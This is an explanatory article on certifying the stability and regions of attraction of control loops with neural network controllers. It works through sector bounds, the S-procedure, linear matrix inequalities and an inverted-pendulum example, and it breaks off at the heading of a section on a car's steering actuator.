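# Stability and reachability certificates for feedback loops with neural network controllers

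## What a certificate proves about a loop with a neural network in it

A stability certificate for a neural network controller is a mathematical proof that the controller will bring a physical system to rest at the intended point or keep it within stated limits. Control engineers use "plant" to mean either the physical system, such as an aircraft, a pendulum or a wind turbine, or its mathematical model. At each time step, the controller reads the plant's state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and computes an input, such as a torque, that changes the state. The controller then reads the new state, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, and imitation learning, which copies an expert's actions, often produce networks that steer well in trials, but neither method provides a proof.

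For one family of certificates, the analyst replaces each nonlinear part of the network with a quadratic inequality that the part always satisfies. An optimization program then searches for a single function of the state that decreases at every step for any behavior the inequalities allow. If the program finds such a function, the function proves that the loop is stable.

### The closed loop, its equilibrium and its region of attraction

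In the simplest setting the plant is linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller u(k) = π(x(k)) is a feedforward network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, and every layer except the last then applies a scalar activation function to each entry. For this loop, *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) defines an equilibrium as a state x* with x* = Ax* + Bu* and u* = π(x*), so a loop that starts at x* stays there. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the state converges to x*. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it remain close and converge to it. Stability is global if the region of attraction is the whole state space,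 and otherwise local.

A loop with one state and one neuron is small enough to solve by hand:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k))

The plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and the network, with activation function tanh, is u = −0.7 tanh(x). Without control, the state grows by a fifth at every step. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the loop behaves like x(k+1) = 0.5x(k). Far from zero, tanh(x) flattens out towards −1 or +1, so the control input stays below 0.7 in magnitude, while the plant's own growth, 0.2x, has no limit. The growth and the control input cancel where 0.2x = 0.7 tanh(x), which at nonzero x happens at about 3.49 and −3.49. The loop converges to zero from any state in the open interval between those points, which is the region of attraction of zero, and diverges from any state beyond them.

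The reachable set at a given time contains all the states that the loop can occupy at that time if it starts anywhere in a given initial set. Suppose that the loop above starts somewhere between 1 and 2. The right-hand side of its equation increases with x, so the endpoints of each interval move to the endpoints of the next. After one step the state lies between 0.67 and 1.73, and after two steps between 0.39 and 1.41. With several state variables and a real network, tracking endpoints is no longer enough, and a certificate supplies a larger set that contains the reachable set. A certified region of attraction must instead lie inside the true one.

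### Why simulations do not settle the matter

A single diverging trajectory in simulation refutes a claim of stability, but no finite number of converging trajectories proves one, because the region of attraction contains infinitely many starting states and convergence concerns unlimited time. In the loop above, the trajectory from 3.49 converges and the one from 3.50 diverges, yet after ten steps they have only reached about 3.47 and 3.53. Finer sampling also soon requires too much computation, since ten values for each coordinate of a twelve-state model make 10¹² trajectories. Sampled trajectories show only part of the reachable set, so they cannot prove that the loop never enters an unsafe state. Yin and colleagues accept Monte Carlo simulation, which runs trials from random starting states, as a way to investigate stability, but they note that it lacks formal guarantees.

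A Lyapunov function makes it possible to treat all trajectories at once. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step than before it. The usual choice is quadratic, V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), with a symmetric matrix P that is positive definite, which means that V is positive for every x other than x*. Take x* = 0 and suppose that V falls at each step by at least ε|x(k)|², for some fixed ε above zero. Adding up the falls from the first step to any later one gives

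ε (|x(0)|² + |x(1)|² + … + |x(k)|²) ≤ V(x(0))

since V cannot drop below zero. The sum stays finite however long the loop runs, so its terms must shrink to zero, and the state converges. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, prove stability by this summation.

V often decreases only in part of the state space. The analyst then needs a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits inside that part. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to increase, so V keeps decreasing. This set is the certified region, and it is an ellipsoid when V is quadratic. Without such a set, a solution of the local optimization problem may not certify stability. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives the example of the loop x(k+1) = 2x(k) on the set x² ≤ 1/4. The local problem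 has a solution, but the state doubles at each step and soon leaves the set.

Any such proof applies only to the model of the plant. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to control wind turbines so that they support the frequency of a small power grid. Their stability condition applies to a linear model with four states: the diesel generator's speed deviation, mechanical power and valve position, and the turbine's rotor speed. They rely on simulation for the full nonlinear model of a 33-node grid. The condition also has no term for a sudden change of load, so it shows that the frequency settles but not that it stays within its limits until then. The evidence that it stays within them also comes from simulation.

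### Replacing an activation function by an inequality

If V is quadratic and the whole loop is linear, checking that V decreases is routine matrix algebra. The activation functions make the loop nonlinear, so the first step is to separate them from the rest. The inputs of all activation functions form a vector v, and their outputs form a vector w. The plant, the weights and the biases connect x, v and w by linear equations, and the only nonlinear relation is w = φ(v), where φ applies the activation function to each entry. Vahedi Noori and colleagues call the result a Lurye-type interconnection, a linear system in feedback with a static nonlinear function.

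The second step replaces the equation w = φ(v) with an inequality that follows from it. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, does this using the gain of a neuron, which is its output divided by its input. For tanh, the gain tanh(v)/v always lies between 0 and 1. Rewriting the network in terms of these gains does not change its behaviour. Kretchmar then lets each gain take any value between 0 and 1, and calls the result the testable version of the controller, as opposed to the applied version that runs on the plant. The testable version includes the real network's behaviour among many others, so a proof for the testable version also holds for the real network. The proof is conservative because it must also cover behaviours that the network never shows, and it may fail because of them.

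In its general form the inequality is a quadratic constraint, which requires that a fixed quadratic expression in v and w never be negative. The most common one is the sector bound. A function φ lies in the global sector [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v

which means that its graph runs between the two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. Both tanh and ReLU, the function that returns v for positive v and zero otherwise, lie in the sector [0, 1]. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, write the same condition with a 2-by-2 matrix whose rows are (−2αβ, α+β) and (α+β, −2); multiplying out gives twice the product above.

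Yin and colleagues find that the global sector is often too coarse for stability analysis, and *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) also favours local sectors, because they give larger certified regions. A local sector has to hold only for inputs in a stated interval. On the interval from −c to c, tanh lies in the sector [tanh(c)/c, 1], so for c = 2 the lower slope is 0.48, compared with 0 for the global sector. If the equilibrium of the loop is not at zero, the two lines that bound the sector have to pass through the point of the graph where the neuron sits at equilibrium. For tanh, the lower slope is then the slope of the flatter of the two chords from this point to the ends of the interval. For a neuron that rests at an input of 1, with inputs between −1 and 3, the lower slope is only 0.12, even though the interval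 is the same length as before, because tanh is flatter farther from zero.

Shortening the input interval around zero does not tighten the sector for ReLU, because its output is zero for all negative inputs and the lower slope stays at 0. The sector is narrower around a positive resting input. With rest at 1 and inputs between −1 and 3, it is [0.5, 1], and if the interval contains only positive inputs, ReLU is the identity and the sector shrinks to a line. Whatever the interval, a quadratic constraint cannot distinguish ReLU from its reflection through the origin, because a quadratic expression has the same value at (v, w) and at (−v, −w). Vahedi Noori and colleagues call this sign invariance.

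A slope bound compares any two points of the graph instead of comparing each point with a fixed one. A function has slopes in [0, 1] if

0 ≤ (φ(v₂) − φ(v₁)) / (v₂ − v₁) ≤ 1 for all v₁ ≠ v₂

and again both tanh and ReLU qualify. On an interval the bound for tanh tightens as well, since its smallest slope occurs at the ends. For inputs between −1.91 and 1.91 the slopes lie in [0.084, 1], while the local sector is [0.50, 1]. The lower limit is weaker for the slopes, but the slope bound connects different neurons, or the same neuron at different times, and the sector bound cannot do that.

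### The multiplier, worked through for one neuron

Return to the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)), write w for tanh(x), and try V(x) = x². The change of V in one step is

(1.2x − 0.7w)² − x² = 0.44x² − 1.68xw + 0.49w²

For unrestricted w this expression can be positive, for instance at w = 0. It only has to be negative for those pairs (x, w) that satisfy the sector inequality (w − αx)(x − w) ≥ 0. The way to bring that condition in is to multiply the left side of the sector inequality by a number λ ≥ 0 and add it to the change of V:

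(0.44 − λα)x² + (λ(1 + α) − 1.68)xw + (0.49 − λ)w²

Suppose this sum is negative for every pair other than (0, 0). Wherever the sector inequality holds, the added term is zero or positive, so the change of V is no larger than the sum and is also negative. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure and the weight λ a multiplier. The sum is negative for all nonzero pairs exactly when a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix is negative definite. Its diagonal entries are the coefficients of x² and w², and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of xw. It is enough to check that the upper left entry is negative and the determinant is positive.

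With the global sector, α is 0 and the upper left entry is 0.44 for every multiplier, so the test fails. This happens because the lower edge of the sector is w = 0, which means no control action and leaves the unstable loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k). With ReLU in place of tanh, the same failure would reflect real instability, because the controller's output is zero at negative states and the loop diverges from all of them.

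If x is restricted to the interval from −1.91 to 1.91, tanh(x)/x is at least 0.5, so the sector is [0.5, 1]. The multiplier λ = 1.2 then gives the matrix with rows (−0.16, 0.06) and (0.06, −0.71). Its upper left entry is negative and its determinant is 0.11, so the matrix is negative definite and V falls throughout the interval. The interval is also a sublevel set of V, namely x² ≤ 1.91², so no trajectory leaves it, and every trajectory that starts inside converges to zero. Any multiplier from 0.96 to 8.24 would also work. The matrix guarantees that x² shrinks by at least 15% per step. The actual decrease is at least 27%, because |x| itself shrinks by at least 15% per step inside the interval.

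How far does the method go? Up to a factor of four, the determinant for a general lower slope α is

−(1 − α)²λ² + (1.6 + 1.4α)λ − 1.96

and some λ makes this positive exactly when 1.6 + 1.4α > 2.8(1 − α), that is, when α is above 2/7. As α comes down towards 2/7, the choice of multipliers narrows. At α = 0.3, which covers the interval up to 3.32, only values between about 1.57 and 2.55 work, and at 2/7 the window closes around 1.96. The ratio tanh(x)/x falls to 2/7 at |x| of about 3.49, where the network's push and the plant's growth balance. The certified intervals thus fill the entire true region of attraction.

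### Why larger loops lose this exactness

The S-procedure adds no conservatism in this loop because there is only one sector inequality. This follows from the S-lemma, which Derinkuyu and Pınar trace to a proof by Yakubovich in 1971. Under the lemma, a suitable multiplier always exists if one quadratic inequality implies another and the first holds strictly at some point. Lecture notes from Princeton University show why the strict point is needed, using the inequality −x² ≥ 0. It is true only at x = 0, so it implies −x² + x ≥ 0, but no multiplier proves the implication. Sectors with α < β always satisfy the condition because there are points strictly between the two lines.

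The guarantee no longer holds with two or more constraints. Orlitzky's *The S-Lemma* contrasts this with linear inequalities, where Farkas's lemma supplies multipliers for any number of constraints. A network has at least one constraint for each neuron, so the S-procedure can fail to prove a property that is true, although any proof it does find is valid.

A second loss comes from treating neurons separately. The example's controller can be built from two neurons with the same input, u = −1.7 tanh(x) + tanh(x), without changing the control law or the true region. But the two sector inequalities allow the first neuron to be on its lower line while the second is on its upper line, which is impossible for identical neurons with the same input. In that case x(k+1) = (2.2 − 1.7α)x(k), and the loop converges only if α exceeds 12/17. The ratio tanh(x)/x stays above 12/17 only up to |x| of about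 1.17, so sector bounds alone can certify at most a third of the interval. A slope bound across the two neurons forces equal inputs to give equal outputs, so the full interval can be certified again. Vahedi Noori and colleagues set out the general constraint for many copies of one slope-restricted function.

Adding states causes further problems. A quadratic V certifies only ellipsoids, but true regions of attraction can have any shape. In the one-neuron example, the loop is stable for all functions in the sector if it is stable for all straight lines in the sector, but this property fails in higher dimensions. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it holds generally, and Kalman proposed a related conjecture about slopes in 1957. LTH's *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017) records in its short chronology of the subject that both conjectures are false.

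### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

Once there are dozens of neurons, a computer searches for the multipliers. With V(x) = px² in place of x², the matrix of the example has diagonal entries 0.44p − λα and 0.49p − λ and off-diagonal entries −0.84p + λ(1 + α)/2, all linear in the unknowns p and λ. Requiring such a matrix to be positive or negative definite gives a linear matrix inequality (LMI). A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. The problem has the same form for a full network, where the unknowns are the matrix P and one multiplier per neuron.

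These problems are convex, so the average of two solutions is also a solution, and a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993) point out in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* that a wide variety of control problems take this form and that computers solve them very efficiently. Strict inequalities need a little care in numerical work, so Yin and colleagues replace "less than zero" with "at most −ε times the identity matrix", where ε = 10⁻⁶.

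Anyone can check a positive answer without trusting the solver, by substituting P and the multipliers into the matrix and computing its eigenvalues. A negative answer shows only that no combination of P and multipliers satisfies the LMIs for the chosen inequalities and intervals. With several neurons, the S-procedure may have missed a quadratic V that decreases at every step, and the loop may be stable even if no such V exists.

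### Constraints that hold over time

Some components of a loop have memory, such as a delay or a sluggish actuator, and no inequality between their present input and present output describes them well. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) instead requires a quadratic expression in linearly filtered versions of the input and output signals to be nonnegative when summed over time. Individual terms can be negative without invalidating the proof, because the Lyapunov argument sums over all the steps. The constraint is "hard" if the sum is nonnegative up to every finite time and "soft" if this holds only in the limit of infinite time. A quadratic constraint is the special case in which the filter leaves the signals unchanged and every term is nonnegative. The same calculation can also bound the L2 gain of the loop, the largest ratio of output to input signal size, where size is the square root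 of the signal's energy over time.

### Origins

The sector method is much older than neural controllers. LTH's chronology begins with Lur'e and Postnikov, who asked in 1944 which linear systems remain stable in feedback with a nonlinear function, and it credits Popov with a solution in 1960. The S-procedure came out of the same field, and *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) traces it from control theory into optimization, geometry and linear algebra. According to KTH's *Integral quadratic constraints*, Yakubovich introduced the IQC in the 1960s. The framework in general use comes from *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1997). Its stability theorem places a condition on the linear part of the loop at every frequency, and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma converts that condition into an LMI. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for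 Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Packard and Balas) later related the theorem to time-domain inequalities of Lyapunov type.

A group at Colorado State University brought neural networks into this framework around 2000, with Kretchmar's dissertation and the journal article *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001). They wanted a network that could learn while running alongside a conventional controller, without ever making the loop unstable. Kretchmar explains that certifying the weights before and after each update is not enough, because the loop can be stable with either set of weights but unstable during the transition between them. The group therefore treated the changing weights as another uncertain component. Kretchmar tried both IQCs and an older tool called μ-analysis. He acknowledged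 that μ-analysis gave only a good indication of stability for a learning network, because the commercial software assumed uncertainty that is linear and constant in time. The IQC test gave a guarantee, but it took longer to compute and ran on an unsupported beta version of the software.

The method finds a box around the current weights within which the certificate holds. When learning brings the weights to the edge of the box, the computer has to find a new one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability* (Anderson, Young and colleagues) reports a test on a simulated distillation column whose behaviour differed from the design model. The summed squared error was 0.646 with the nominal controller, 0.286 with a robust controller and 0.243 with the robust controller plus the learning network. Learning without the boxes eventually reached the same performance, but with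 periods of instability along the way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, and again found a range of weights with guaranteed stability.

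## An inverted pendulum and its certified ellipse

Unlike the Colorado group, which certified networks that were still learning, Yin and colleagues analyse a network after training, when its weights are fixed. They use local sectors to find an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, a mass on a rod that stands above its pivot and falls over unless a motor at the pivot corrects it. The state consists of the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω, so the certified region is an ellipse.

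### Separating the activation functions from the rest

The pendulum's controller has two layers of activation functions. From the state x it computes

v¹ = W¹x + b¹ and w¹ = φ(v¹)

v² = W²w¹ + b² and w² = φ(v²)

u = W³w² + b³

where the superscripts number the layers. If v and w again collect the inputs and outputs of all activation functions, a single fixed matrix, filled with the weights, the biases and zeros, produces u and v from x, w and the constant 1. The rewriting is exact and works for any number of layers. With two states, one control input and 64 neurons, the matrix has 65 rows and 67 columns, most of whose entries are zero.

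One pass of the equilibrium state x* through the network gives the resting values v*, w* and u*. If each equation above is subtracted from its counterpart at rest, the biases cancel:

v¹ − v¹* = W¹(x − x*)

v² − v²* = W²(w¹ − w¹*)

u − u* = W³(w² − w²*)

The sectors have to use the same deviations. For neuron i, write Δvᵢ and Δwᵢ for the distances of its input and output from their resting values. The offset local sector is then

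(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0

for all inputs in the neuron's interval. The left side is zero at the equilibrium, and the proof depends on that. Suppose that the analyst used lines through the origin instead, and that the neuron rested at a point strictly between them. The left side would then be positive at the equilibrium, where the Lyapunov function V does not change. The sum of the change in V and the weighted constraint could not be zero or negative there unless the neuron's multiplier were zero, so its constraint would be useless.

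### From one interval to all the sectors

A local sector needs an interval, and a network has as many intervals as neurons. Yin and colleagues assume intervals only for the inputs of the first layer and calculate the others. Take a neuron in the next layer with incoming weights y₁, …, yₙ and bias b. If the output wⱼ of each preceding neuron lies within rⱼ of a midpoint cⱼ, the new neuron's input lies between

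b + y₁c₁ + … + yₙcₙ − (|y₁|r₁ + … + |yₙ|rₙ)

and

b + y₁c₁ + … + yₙcₙ + (|y₁|r₁ + … + |yₙ|rₙ)

The sum reaches its maximum when each preceding output is at the end of its range that raises the sum, and its minimum when each is at the other end. The activation function maps this input interval to an output interval, and the calculation moves on to the next layer.

For example, suppose two neurons in the first layer have the activation function tanh, rest at zero and receive inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Their outputs then lie between −0.462 and 0.462, and their sectors are [0.92, 1]. A neuron in the second layer combines these outputs with weights 1.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.3. Its input rests at 0.3 and can deviate by up to (1.5 + 1) × 0.462 = 1.16, so it lies between −0.86 and 1.46. The flatter of the two chords from the resting point to the ends of this interval has slope 0.52, so the sector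 is [0.52, 1]. Without the bias, it would be about [0.71, 1]. The upper bound could also be slightly lower, about 0.98, because no chord from the resting point is as steep as the tangent at zero.

This calculation treats the two outputs as independent. If both neurons had the same input, their outputs would be equal, and the combined signal would stay within 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.23 of its resting value, a fifth of the calculated distance. Each further layer can add a similar overestimate.

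### The two conditions

Theorem 1 of Yin and colleagues assumes that the input to each first-layer neuron i stays within a half-width hᵢ of its resting value. It then requires a positive definite matrix P, and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron in the network, such that P and the multipliers satisfy a decrease condition and a containment condition.

The decrease condition is the matrix inequality

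T₁ᵀLT₁ + T₂ᵀQT₂ < 0

in which "< 0" means negative definite. The matrix L has the block rows (AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB) and (BᵀPA, BᵀPB), where A and B are the matrices of the plant. T₁ converts the deviations of x and w into those of x and u, and T₂ converts them into those of v and w. Both consist of network weights, zeros and ones. Q contains the sectors and multipliers, arranged so that its quadratic form is the sum of λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) over all neurons.

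The containment condition requires, for each neuron of the first layer, that the matrix with block rows

(hᵢ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P)

have no negative eigenvalue, where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W¹.

If both conditions hold, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the ellipsoid (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) ≤ 1 lies inside its region of attraction. Both conditions are linear in P and the multipliers, so finding them is a semidefinite program. For a linear plant with two states and the pendulum's network, the program has 67 unknowns, three in P and 64 multipliers. The decrease condition is one 66-by-66 matrix inequality, and the containment condition is 32 inequalities of size 3 by 3. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, restate the theorem and point out that the loop may have other equilibria. The theorem applies only to the one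 at the centre of the ellipsoid.

### Why the conditions are enough

Take a state x(k) in the ellipsoid. By a standard piece of matrix algebra, the Schur complement, the containment condition is equivalent to WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ hᵢ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Wᵢ(x − x*))² ≤ (WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ) × ((x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*)) ≤ hᵢ²

since the last factor is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid. The left side is the squared deviation of the neuron's input, so every first-layer input is in its assumed interval. The later inputs are then in their calculated intervals, and all the sector inequalities hold at step k. In the plane of angle and speed, each first-layer neuron marks out a strip between two parallel lines, and the ellipse has to fit inside all 32 strips.

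Next, multiply the decrease condition from both sides by the vector of deviations (x − x*, w − w*). The plant equation gives x(k+1) − x* = A(x(k) − x*) + B(u(k) − u*), so the part containing L becomes the change in V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*). The result is

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for every state other than the equilibrium. The sectors hold at step k, so no term of the sum is negative, and V must fall.

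The sectors hold only while the state is in the ellipsoid, and the state stays there only because the sectors hold, so the proof uses induction to avoid circularity. If V(x(k)) ≤ 1, the sectors hold at step k, so V(x(k+1)) ≤ 1 and the sectors hold at step k+1, and so on. Because the inequality is strict, there is an ε > 0 such that V falls by at least ε|x(k) − x*|² at each step, and the summation argument from the previous section shows that the state converges.

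### A pendulum certificate small enough to check by hand

The pendulum of Yin and colleagues has a mass of 0.15 kg and a rod of 0.5 m. Its angle obeys

ml²θ̈ = mgl sin θ − μω + u

where u is the motor's torque and μ the friction coefficient. Near the upright position sin θ is close to θ. Replacing it by θ and taking steps of 0.02 seconds gives a linear plant, whose general form appears in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021). With a friction coefficient of 0.05 Nms/rad, it is

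θ(k+1) = θ(k) + 0.02ω(k)

ω(k+1) = 0.392θ(k) + 0.973ω(k) + 0.533u(k)

Without control, the falling motion grows by 7.6% per step. In place of the trained network, take a controller with a single neuron, u = −0.7 tanh(2θ + 0.3ω), which never asks for more than 0.7 Nm. Assume a half-width of 1, so that the sector is [0.76, 1], and try

V = 10θ² + 4θω + ω²

With a multiplier of 1 and the variables ordered θ, ω, w, the matrix of the decrease condition has rows (−1.325, 0.087, 0.869), (0.087, −0.039, −0.114) and (0.869, −0.114, −0.861). Its eigenvalues are about −2.00, −0.20 and −0.02, all negative, so the condition holds.

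The size of the ellipse is still open. Multiplying P and all the multipliers by the same positive number leaves the decrease condition true, so this condition determines only which shapes are allowed. Containment fixes the scale. On the set V ≤ c, the largest value of (2θ + 0.3ω)² is c/2.4, and it must not exceed the squared half-width of 1. The certified region is therefore

10θ² + 4θω + ω² ≤ 2.4

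and the P of the theorem is the matrix of V divided by 2.4. A pendulum released from rest converges from any angle up to 0.49 rad, or 28 degrees. One that passes through the upright position converges from any speed up to 1.55 rad/s.

### How wide to make the first interval

Widening the interval widens the strips that confine the ellipse, so the ellipse can be larger. It also loosens the sectors, which makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy, until no P satisfies it. In the one-neuron loop, the V above passes the test for half-widths h up to about 1.79, and the certified set is V ≤ 2.4h².

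| Half-width h | Lower slope of the sector | Certified set | Largest angle at rest (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | V ≤ 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | V ≤ 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.762 | V ≤ 2.40 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.603 | V ≤ 5.40 | 0.73 |
| 1.75 | 0.538 | V ≤ 7.35 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 0.482 | none | none |

The failure at 2.0 would occur with any choice of V. At small angles the controller's torque is 1.4θ and gravity's is 0.735θ, so a controller weakened by a factor below 0.525 cannot hold the pendulum. For half-widths above about 1.80 the sector includes such controllers, so no Lyapunov function can certify it. The real loop has a limit at the same input. At an angle of about 0.90 rad, where the neuron's input is 1.80, the controller's torque balances gravity in the linear model, and the pendulum stays there instead of returning upright.

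In deeper networks the sectors deteriorate much earlier, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Suppose every neuron in the second layer has 32 incoming weights of magnitude 0.2 and no bias. A first-layer half-width of 0.1 then allows second-layer inputs up to 0.64, where the sector's lower slope is 0.88. A half-width of 0.5 allows inputs up to 2.96, and the lower slope drops to 0.34, while the first layer's is still 0.92.

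The sector slopes depend nonlinearly on the half-width, so the half-width cannot be an unknown in the semidefinite program. The analyst has to choose a value, solve the program and repeat with another. Yin and colleagues use 0.5 for all 32 first-layer neurons of the pendulum controller. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) uses 0.345 on a pendulum of the same mass and length. Its smaller network, with two layers of five tanh neurons, imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step and can be too slow to run directly.

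### Why the program minimizes the trace

Many matrices P usually satisfy both conditions, and the analyst wants the one with the largest ellipsoid. In the plane, the area is π divided by the square root of det P, so a smaller determinant gives a larger area. The logarithm of the determinant is concave, so minimizing it is not a convex problem. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is linear in P and fits directly into a semidefinite program. Yin and colleagues suggest minimizing the trace or another measure related to the volume.

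The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues of P, and each eigenvalue is 1/a², where a is the length of a semi-axis of the ellipsoid. A small trace therefore rules out short axes. In the plane, the area is at least 2π/trace(P), since the geometric mean of the two eigenvalues cannot exceed their average.

Minimizing the trace does not always select the largest ellipse. A circle with both eigenvalues equal to 1 has trace 2 and area 3.14, while an ellipse with eigenvalues 0.1 and 4 has trace 4.1 and area 4.97. If both were feasible, the program would select the circle. In the hand-checked certificate, the angle contributes 4.17 to the trace of 4.58 and the speed only 0.42, so in radians and seconds the program mainly widens the ellipse in angle. It could select a different ellipse if speed were measured in other units.

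### The trained network, the sine and the torque limit

Yin and colleagues certify a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, which they trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. During training, the network output the mean of a normal distribution, and the learning program drew the torque from that distribution to try out different actions. After training, they used the mean itself as the torque. They kept all biases at zero, which puts the equilibrium at θ = 0 and ω = 0 with no torque. Every neuron's input and output are then zero at the equilibrium, so the offset sectors reduce to ordinary local sectors. The offsets matter in their other example, a car on a curve.

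Theorem 1 covers linear plants, but the pendulum contains sin θ. Yin and colleagues write gravity's torque as mglθ − mglq, where

q = θ − sin θ

The linear part stays in the plant, and q joins the activation functions as another nonlinear component with input θ. The ratio q/θ rises with the size of the angle, from 0 at the upright position to (θ̄ − sin θ̄)/θ̄ at the largest angle allowed, θ̄. Yin and colleagues allow angles up to 2.5 rad in either direction, which gives the sector [0, 0.7606]. The certificate must then hold for any gravity torque between 24% and 100% of its linear value, even if this percentage changes at every step. The ellipse must also stay within the allowed angles, which adds a containment condition with θ̄ as the half-width and (1, 0) as the row. Yin and colleagues also constrain the slope of q with the off-by-one constraint, which links successive time steps and is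 one of the dynamic IQCs in the next section.

The range of angles involves the same compromise as the half-width. For angles within 0.73 rad, or 42 degrees, the ratio is at most 0.0865, which rounds up to the sector [0, 0.087], and gravity differs from its linear value by less than a tenth. Combined with a first-layer half-width of 0.1, this range makes the pendulum model almost linear but leaves much less space for the ellipse. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis* uses [0, 0.41] for angles within 1.4 rad, although the tighter sector [0, 0.30] would also be valid.

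The hand-checked ellipse also holds for the real sine. It contains no angle above 0.64 rad, so the sector [0, 0.087] applies. For a fixed state, the next state depends linearly on the ratios tanh(v)/v, which lies between 0.76 and 1, and sin θ/θ, which lies between 0.913 and 1. Because V is convex, its value after the step is greatest at one of the four combinations of extreme ratios, and V decreases at all four. One layer of 32 neurons and the sine would give 2³³ combinations, more than eight billion. Multipliers avoid checking them all and add only one unknown per component.

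A real motor also has a maximum torque. Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, use the same trained network and limit its output to 0.7 Nm. When the rod is horizontal, gravity exerts a torque of 0.735 Nm, slightly more than the limit, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum still there. At 0.73 rad, the motor needs 0.49 Nm to counter gravity and has 0.21 Nm left to push the pendulum back.

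Saturation, which clips the commanded torque at the 0.7 Nm limit, also has a local sector. Interval propagation through the output layer gives the largest torque ū that the network can output. If ū is at most 0.7 Nm, clipping never occurs. Otherwise the applied torque is between 0.7/ū and 1 times the commanded torque, so the sector is [0.5, 1] when ū is 1.4 Nm. Yin and colleagues treat the car's steering limit the same way.

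Zhang and colleagues instead express saturation exactly with two ReLU neurons, using

sat(u) = ReLU(1.4 − ReLU(0.7 − u)) − 0.7

Their reason is partly technical, since their method requires a network whose last layer has an identity weight matrix, and this formula provides one. The formula represents saturation exactly, but replacing its two ReLUs with sectors can loosen the analysis. If requests reach 1.4 Nm, each ReLU has the sector [0.5, 1] around its resting input. Treated independently, the two sectors allow the torque to shrink to a quarter of the request, whereas real saturation never removes more than half.

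For the linearized pendulum with this limit, Zhang and colleagues obtain an ellipse with an area of 1.76 rad²/s from measured data, using a test equivalent to Theorem 1. Yin and colleagues plot their ellipse for the nonlinear pendulum, the strips that confine the ellipse, and some simulated trajectories.

### Which friction coefficient?

Yin and colleagues give a friction coefficient of 0.5 Nms/rad, while Zhang and colleagues give 0.05 for the same pendulum and network. The higher value makes the controller's task much easier, because a small deviation from upright takes about 0.52 seconds to double when the motor applies no torque, compared with about 0.18 seconds at the lower value.

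The smaller value, 0.05, is probably right. Yin and colleagues took the example from *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), which uses the same mass and length and a friction of 0.05. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* also uses 0.05. The value 0.5 appears again in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis* and *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, both later than the first version of Yin and colleagues' paper. A misplaced decimal point that others copied would explain the pattern, but we can't tell from the printed values alone which number the original computation used.

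Errors in such parameters can invalidate a certificate. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately started from a model without friction and with a mass 0.05 kg too low, and the region predicted to be safe was larger than the true region of attraction. More friction can also invalidate an existing certificate, even though it slows the fall. If the friction in the hand-checked example is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the function 10θ² + 4θω + ω² no longer satisfies the decrease condition for the sector [0.76, 1]. The function 140θ² + 16θω + ω² does, so the loop can still be certified with a different ellipse.

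## A car with an uncertain steering actuator

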